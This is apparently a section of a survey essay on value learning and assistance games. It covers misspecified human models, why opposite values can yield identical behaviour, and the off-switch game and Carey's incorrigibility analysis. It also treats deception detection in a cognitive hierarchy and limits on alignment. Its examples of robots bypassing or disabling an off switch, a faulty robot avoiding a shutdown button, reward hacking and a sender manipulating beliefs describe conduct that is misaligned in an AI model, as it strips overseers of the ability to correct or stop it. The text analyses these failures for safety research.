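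In one of its examples, a short-sighted human goes to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger, or she would have gone there.

Some errors in the assistant's model of human reasoning matter more than others. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows by construction that small biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

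A small error in a robot's model of how a person acts can cause a large error in what it infers she wants. Suppose a woman opens the top cupboard once in a thousand times when she wants tea and once in a million when she wants coffee, and the robot has these two probabilities swapped. Each is off by less than 0.001, but when she opens the cupboard, the evidence favours tea by a thousand to one and the robot takes it to favour coffee by the same ratio.

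### Opposite values, same behaviour

All these methods assume something about how people turn values into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that we cannot derive this assumption from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, and an observer sees only the resulting policy.

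Suppose a woman always chooses coffee if there is any, tea if the coffee has run out, and water if there is nothing else. Here are two explanations:

| | Value of coffee | Value of tea | Value of water | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes coffee | 2 | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest value |
| She hates coffee | −2 | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest value |

Both explanations predict the same choice from every selection of drinks, so watching her for longer will never show which is right. But an assistant that accepts the first brings her coffee, and one that accepts the second brings her water. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

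Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably tell the assistant whether she likes coffee or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reward–planner pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

Some explanations are simpler still. Any pair determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum. In the first, she values nothing and just follows the policy. In the second, she values doing exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. The third reverses the signs of the second, so she values not doing what she does, and everything she does is a mistake.

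A reasonable explanation needs more information because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the strange ones, but they leave this as a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

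More computing power would not help, because the argument holds even if the assistant knows the person's policy perfectly and can calculate without limit. The assistant needs a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which values are plausible or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

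### Unknown depth

A designer might rule out the strange planners by assuming that people always choose the best response to what they expect from others. If the assistant doesn't know how deeply a person reasons, opposite values can still produce the same behaviour. In Tian and colleagues' model of repeated matching pennies, a level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat their last choice. Working out the best responses gives four rules, each of which fits both a player who wants the coins to match and one who wants them to differ:

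| What the player does | Level if she wants a match | Level if she wants a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the opponent's last choice | 0 | 2 |
| Switches from her own last choice | 1 | 1 |
| Does the opposite of the opponent's last choice | 2 | 0 |
| Repeats her own last choice | 3 | 3 |

A player who copies her opponent's last move may want to match and expect a repeat, or she may want to differ and expect a switch. No number of rounds will show which explanation is right. At levels 1 and 3, even knowing her level does not help.

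In other games, uncertainty about how deeply the human reasons only weakens the evidence. If the robot in the block game thinks the human is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic, seeing a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 1 for the pragmatic robot.

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes an algorithm that estimates people's rewards and intelligence levels together. With simulated players, its reward estimates correlated strongly with the true parameters. These players reasoned exactly as the algorithm assumed, so its advantage over other methods in this test was mainly a sanity check. The paper also applies the algorithm to human driving data, where the drivers' true rewards are unknown.

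### Inferring limits along with goals

An assistant can do better if its designer supplies a list of possible limits on the user's reasoning. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) designed an assistant that suggests actions and leaves the decision to the user. It starts with a family of possible reward functions and a family of possible biases, and updates its beliefs about both after each response. In their model, the user first thinks of an action and then weighs it against the suggestion, so a biased user may reject good advice.

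The assistant also considers what it will learn from the user's response when it plans its suggestions. A suggestion that different types of user would answer differently reveals more about the user than one that everybody would accept. In simulated tasks of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, an assistant that inferred the user's biases got better results for the user than one that ignored them.

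Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, studied people who plan well but forget what they have seen. Their simulated user has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. At every step, she forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0, she looks once and goes straight to the correct end. At 0.4 she looks several times before setting off, and at 0.7 she goes back to check. At 1 she guesses without looking.

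To infer θ, an observer has to consider what she might remember at each moment. An exact calculation at step t takes time proportional to |S|ᵗ · t!, where |S| is the number of states. Zhu, Katt and Kaski instead simulate a limited number of possible memories for each candidate value of θ, and give more weight to those that explain her actions. The time per step then grows only in proportion to t. The average error in θ had fallen by 90% by step 45 and by 95% by step 78, and was 0.0087 after 100 steps.

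They then trained an assistant that could remind the user of what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell her what to do. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less and mixed reminders and instructions at moderate values. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on instructions because the user would soon forget a reminder.

These results come from simulated users whose memories worked as the observer assumed, and the true θ was always one of the candidates. The observer also knew that the user wanted to reach the matching end. Otherwise, it could have mistaken her return to the first room for a wish to be there. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can infer a user's memory limit when it knows her goal, which is easier than inferring both.

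A robot can also choose situations that reveal more about what people want. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot steers people towards points where different goals call for different actions. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this revealed people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. But the robot is told in advance how people pursue each goal. The woman who likes coffee and the one who hates it make the same choice in every situation, so steering could not distinguish them.

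### When the deeper reasoner has other goals

In the cases so far, the wrong model was an honest mistake between partners. If the two sides want different things, the one that models more levels can exploit the other's mistake. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing.

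The receiver is at level 1, counting levels as for the kitchen robot. It believes the sender either makes random offers or insists on keeping some minimum share. A sender with a minimum starts with very low offers and raises them after rejections, so the receiver should hold out for more. Rejections have no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept anything that sender offers.

A level-2 sender can predict all this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting. Low offers do not count against the random explanation, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. The receiver cannot consider that the sender is manipulating its beliefs, because its models stop one level too low. In these simulations, the sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver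 expected.

Alon and colleagues' remedy, the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), lets the receiver notice that something is wrong without understanding what. It adds two checks for each type of sender the receiver can imagine:

- **Typical behaviour:** the receiver simulates offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. If the real offers compress unusually well or badly, they don't fit. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to look random.
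- **Expected reward:** the receiver compares its total earnings with the range it would expect from that type.

The receiver rules out any type that fails either check for the rest of the game. If none remains, it rejects every further offer. These rejections also deprive the receiver of money, but the sender can foresee them and has a reason to avoid them. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random but had to vary its offers and give more away. The ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

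The same approach limited losses in a zero-sum game. A level-2 player who bluffed lost 2 points a round to a level-3 opponent who saw through the bluff. With the checks, the level-2 player noticed that the opponent's behaviour didn't fit its expectations and switched to the action with the best worst case, after which neither side gained.

When the protection's settings were strict, the receiver mistook random senders for deceivers and ended games that would have earned it money. Some settings cut its earnings against the deceptive sender by more than half, and no setting was best against every sender. A deceiver that knows the checks can also stay just inside their limits.

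Alon and colleagues suggest that similar checks could help detect language models that manipulate their users, but they tested only simulated players. The checks also cannot distinguish a deceiver from an honest partner whom the receiver has modelled badly, so a receiver that retaliates may punish someone for its own error. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response when the evidence is weak.

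## Do these limits count against value-learning proposals?

The complexity results raise the worry that even an assistant with the right model of a person may be unable to plan well enough. This is separate from the problem that a wrong model can mislead an assistant however well it plans. The worry suggests an argument against value learning as a whole. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' summary of earlier work, an optimal assistant would avoid misalignment with human values. But optimal play is intractable in general, so a real assistant will fall short of it, and the guarantee won't apply.

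The human has the same difficulty. The assistant's half of a jointly optimal policy may be of little use unless she works out her half and follows it, and people don't solve PSPACE-complete problems before everyday actions such as reaching for a cup.

The hardness results for assistance games, including the one for approximation, describe worst cases. Games with only a few possible goals can be easy to solve. Communication also helps, though designers turn to value learning because people often can't state their goals exactly.

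Structure can also make learning easier. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) studied a learner whose opponent adapts to it. Over T episodes, the learner's average shortfall from its best fixed policy shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This requires that the opponent have limited memory and respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, and that the learner's observations soon reveal which possible world it is in. The result bounds the number of episodes the learner needs, but not the computing time per episode.

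A theorem about optimal play doesn't cover an assistant that can't compute optimal play, but such an assistant may still behave well. How it behaves depends on how much error the theorem's guarantee can tolerate, and the best-known guarantee of this kind is simple enough to check by hand.

### An assistant with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

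- act at once, which bypasses her and earns U
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it or presses the switch

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose the robot is about to throw out a pan of old soup. With probability 0.9, this is worth 5 to the woman in the kitchen. With probability 0.1, she was planning to eat the soup, and throwing it out is worth −20. Acting at once is therefore worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 4.5 on average if she always decides correctly, because she stops the robot whenever throwing out the soup would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action's value to the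 human could be either positive or negative.

If she decides wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 4.5 − 6.5q, so the robot waits only if q is below about 31%. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Highest error rate at which it still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 31% |
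| 1% | 4.75 | 4.95 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.975 | 4.995 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition. The robot gains by waiting exactly when

(|μ| / σ²) · Pr(C) < E[π′(U)].

Here C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(U) is how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. A high variance favours waiting, while a mean far from zero makes it less attractive. If her decisions were as unrelated to U as a lightning strike that cuts the power, the right-hand side would be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting. The paper's example of a human who should not get an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

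The robot needs only level-1 theory of mind to have a reason to wait; at level 0, it sees no benefit in waiting. The human has to tell a good action from a bad one reliably enough, given the robot's confidence, to make waiting worthwhile. Neither of them has to compute a joint optimum. Once the robot has its belief about U and a model of the human, it can compare the three options by computing a few averages. The hardness results matter only if U is hard to estimate, for example because the action begins a long plan.

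A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also covers only one decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U in other ways, it might gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information and deciding for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send a message about her preferences before the robot chooses. In that game too, a robot facing a human who sometimes errs will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

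### A planner that is nearly right

Suppose the robot can only estimate the values of acting and waiting, and each estimate is off by at most η. It will still wait whenever Δ is more than 2η. In the soup example with a 10% chance of harm and a human who never errs, Δ is 2, so errors of less than 1 don't change the robot's choice. With a 1% chance of harm, Δ is 0.2, and errors just above 0.1 can lead the robot to act without waiting for her.

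Approximation is therefore good enough when the planner's error is small compared with the incentive to wait. A guarantee about total reward doesn't ensure this. With a 1% chance of harm, acting at once earns 4.75 and waiting earns 4.95, so a robot that always bypasses the human still gets 96% of the best possible reward. An algorithm guaranteed to earn at least 95% of that reward could therefore produce such a robot. The 1 − 1/e guarantee for assistance games allows even larger departures from optimal behaviour.

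Approximate planners may also systematically overestimate the value of the actions they choose. Suppose a robot compares ten actions that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate will appear to be worth 1.54 on average. Unless the robot corrects for this, it will be overconfident about the action it picks, which weakens its incentive to wait.

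### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot that plans perfectly but may have a mistake in its code. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

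The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so the human can't change its mind by recommending the safe one. In the 5% of cases where the code is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These cases lower the expected reward by 2.5, and all the other cases together can add at most 1.45. Adding a shutdown button that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by continuing.

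If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She then earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the button if it can still reach its goal that way. One proposed remedy gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. Carey finds that a simple version of this works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example by letting the robot reuse the button's parts.

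The theorem about rational humans doesn't apply to this robot because it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. More computing power wouldn't help, since the robot already finds the best plan for the wrong reward. Intractability does contribute to the problem indirectly. A robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter to be safe in this way, and Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, and any approximation may leave out the possibility that turns out to be true.

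Checking the robot's model against behaviour catches only some of these errors. Under one proposal, the robot obeys the human for a trial period and keeps obeying permanently if its model predicted her badly. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts her perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time afterwards.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework but does not construct one.

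### Models of people must be tractable too

People also have limited computing power, and an assistant can use this fact. Iris van Rooij argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that a theory of what the mind computes must describe something a mind with limited resources could compute. If a model implies that people solve a problem in seconds, but some everyday cases of that problem would take any computer centuries, the model must be wrong about those cases, however well it fits small experiments.

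Many psychologists take "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. Van Rooij considers this too strict because it might exclude true theories, and proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) describes the relevant features as "small in practice". By this standard, a method that takes time proportional to 2ᵏ is plausible if k, the number of goals a person has at once, rarely exceeds five.

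By this standard, the optimal human in an assistance game is a poor general model of a person. A pedagogic human who best-responds to a literal robot in a short task is more plausible. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues argue in *Intentional communication* that the complexity of deliberate communication depends on the situation, so a model may suit one task and not another. Complexity is also an imperfect guide to what people find difficult, and *Tractability and the computational mind* describes a case of social reasoning in which the two do not match.

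*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies van Rooij's argument to value learning. Most methods assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people's mistakes are random. Real mistakes are often systematic, partly because many decisions are intractable, so people use rules of thumb. Designers could program in a list of known biases, but the list would omit any that psychologists haven't discovered.

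Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource-rational models, in which a person makes good use of limited time, memory and attention. Such a model can explain many biases at once. For example, habits save the effort of planning, and people may overestimate the risk of extreme events because they judge from a small sample of possibilities. An assistant with a prior over how much a person plans can infer her goal even from a failed plan.

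It can also give more weight to choices she thought about for longer. Suppose she picks the coffee she really prefers 60% of the time when hurried and 95% of the time after reflection. She picks brand A in a hurry, and later picks brand B after some thought. If the assistant started with even odds between the two brands, the odds that she prefers B are 0.4 × 0.95 to 0.6 × 0.05, or almost 13 to 1. Under a model with a single error rate, the two choices would cancel out.

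Some goals are also less plausible because checking whether they have been met is intractable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who values a road network only if it allows a short enough round trip through every town. She would have to solve the travelling salesman problem to know whether a network satisfied her.

None of this helps an assistant determine whether a woman who chooses coffee likes it, or hates it and always picks the worst drink. Finding the lowest value takes as much computation as finding the highest, so tractability can't distinguish the two explanations. Resource rationality can, but only because it assumes that people try to get what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this assumption as an advantage, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

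Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that resource rationality only moves the difficulty elsewhere. If evolution gave people good rules of thumb, it had to find them, and that search is intractable too. An assistant can avoid the search if psychologists have already identified the rules people use, but not if it has to predict a bias by calculating the best use of limited resources.

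### Counting messages instead of computing time

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. The model has N agents and M objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of a task. The agents have their own priors and private information, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

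The published version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that for some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The 2025 proof uses objectives that add up numbers held privately by different agents. To agree about such a sum, two agents have to exchange information about their numbers to roughly the required precision, and the construction demands this for every pair of agents and every objective.

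The bound is modest unless the number of objectives, M, is enormous. Nayebi's example uses five objectives for training language models: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. With 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 332,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes, ignoring constants. Even a million objectives would need only about 8 gigabytes. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore holds only if the number of objectives is exponentially large, for instance if there is a separate one for every possible state of the world. The objectives must also be unrelated, so that agreement on one doesn't help agents agree on the others.

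The factor N² comes from requiring every pair to agree. If 99 AI systems each have to agree with the same person but not with one another, only 99 pairs have to agree instead of 4,950.

A second lower bound grows with the number of states:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. A kitchen described by twenty yes-or-no facts has a D of about a million, so this can be much larger. But the term with D disappears if the agents share a prior, as they do in an assistance game. The bound also covers only agents that first establish a common prior in a particular way, using messages that never rule anything out. Each bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by no more than a constant factor. A woman who says "I want tea" only when she wants tea breaks this rule, because her message eliminates every other possibility.

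Nayebi describes a method for agents with limited computing power to simulate one another by sampling from each other's beliefs. With two agents, one objective, a shared prior and very loose tolerances, the estimated number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, so agreement may be possible in fewer steps.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods of this type. Agents whose priors differ by ν may need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send their first message. If they disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, they may need about a million samples, and exponentially rare events may require exponentially many. Nayebi concludes that limited sampling can't guarantee that every possible state is free of reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. Developers should therefore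 concentrate on the states where failure would be most dangerous.

The number of objectives also matters, so Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values. Nayebi's follow-up, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proposes one for agents that accept correction. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent accept correction in every POMDP of a certain class, which includes tasks where the agent can permanently replace its rewards with higher ones. The proposed agent ranks its objectives in strict order and considers the task only after the safety objectives are satisfied. It would not bypass its off switch for a slightly higher task reward if it evaluates the safety objectives correctly.

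### Five claims of impossibility

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much broader claim that safe and highly capable AI faces five mathematical barriers. Yao assumes that a system is safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophe, and that a capable system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. Yao also assumes that society's tolerance for error falls towards zero as capability grows.

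Yao argues that checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly with the right evidence, which here is an input that leads to disaster. If the result is right, no fast method can check every policy unless P = NP. But developers only have to check the systems they build, and they can design those systems to be checkable. Similarly, programmers routinely write programs that provably halt, even though no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Carey's shutdown module also relies on designing a system so that it can be checked.

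Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a policy chosen at random has zero probability of being safe. This would be a serious obstacle if developers chose policies at random. But a simple switch can stop a factory robot every time someone opens its cage, even though a speed of exactly zero also has measure zero among all possible speeds.

The claim about training data is stronger. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure. Testers can search for failures deliberately, but they may not think of every kind.

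Yao also argues that safety rules contain too much information for any feasible network to store. This holds only if the rules can't be compressed, but Yao calls safety "a highly compressible concept" when reviewing earlier work. The remaining claim is that training a system to be more capable generally makes it less safe. Whether it does depends on the training. Assistance games are a counterexample, because an assistant that infers a person's goals more accurately is both more useful to her and less likely to do something she would object to.

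All five claims rest on what Yao calls the enumeration paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule, but Yao argues that teaching a rule safely requires examples that only a complete list could supply. Learners can generalise, however. AssistanceZero inferred much of a house from a few blocks, although it could have seen only a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Yao's argument is a good reason not to expect a perfect guarantee from examples alone, but it doesn't show that a highly capable system can't be safe.

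### Learning from feedback without recursion

The most common methods of training language models on people's preferences avoid recursive reasoning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to assign each output a score r that explains their choices. Developers then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The usual assumption is that a person prefers output A to output B with probability

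1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is a level-1 model. It attributes preferences to the raters but not beliefs about what the system will learn from them. It doesn't require a search over pairs of policies, so the computation grows manageably with the amount of data.

One drawback of this approach is that it can't recognise teaching. Suppose a rater would naturally choose a concise answer over a long one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. If she wants to teach the system to be concise and picks the shorter answer 99% of the time, the reward model infers a difference of 4.6, because it can't represent the possibility that she is exaggerating to make a point.

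Separating training from use also has a drawback. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Shah and others, which showed that an assistant in an assistance game could satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. Such an assistant can ask a question or postpone a decision when the answer would change what it does next, whereas a system that only maximises a fixed score has no such reason to ask.

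In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that RLHF also cannot simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, learn in polynomial time from a polynomial amount of data, and withstand attacks and changes in circumstances. This limit matters more for a system that serves a whole population than for one person's assistant.

RLHF also lacks the incentive that makes the robot wait in the off-switch game. A system that maximises a fixed reward model is like the robot that is certain what the human wants. Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't change this because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain. Raters can still reward a system for accepting correction, but it then defers because it was trained to, not because it might be wrong about what they want.
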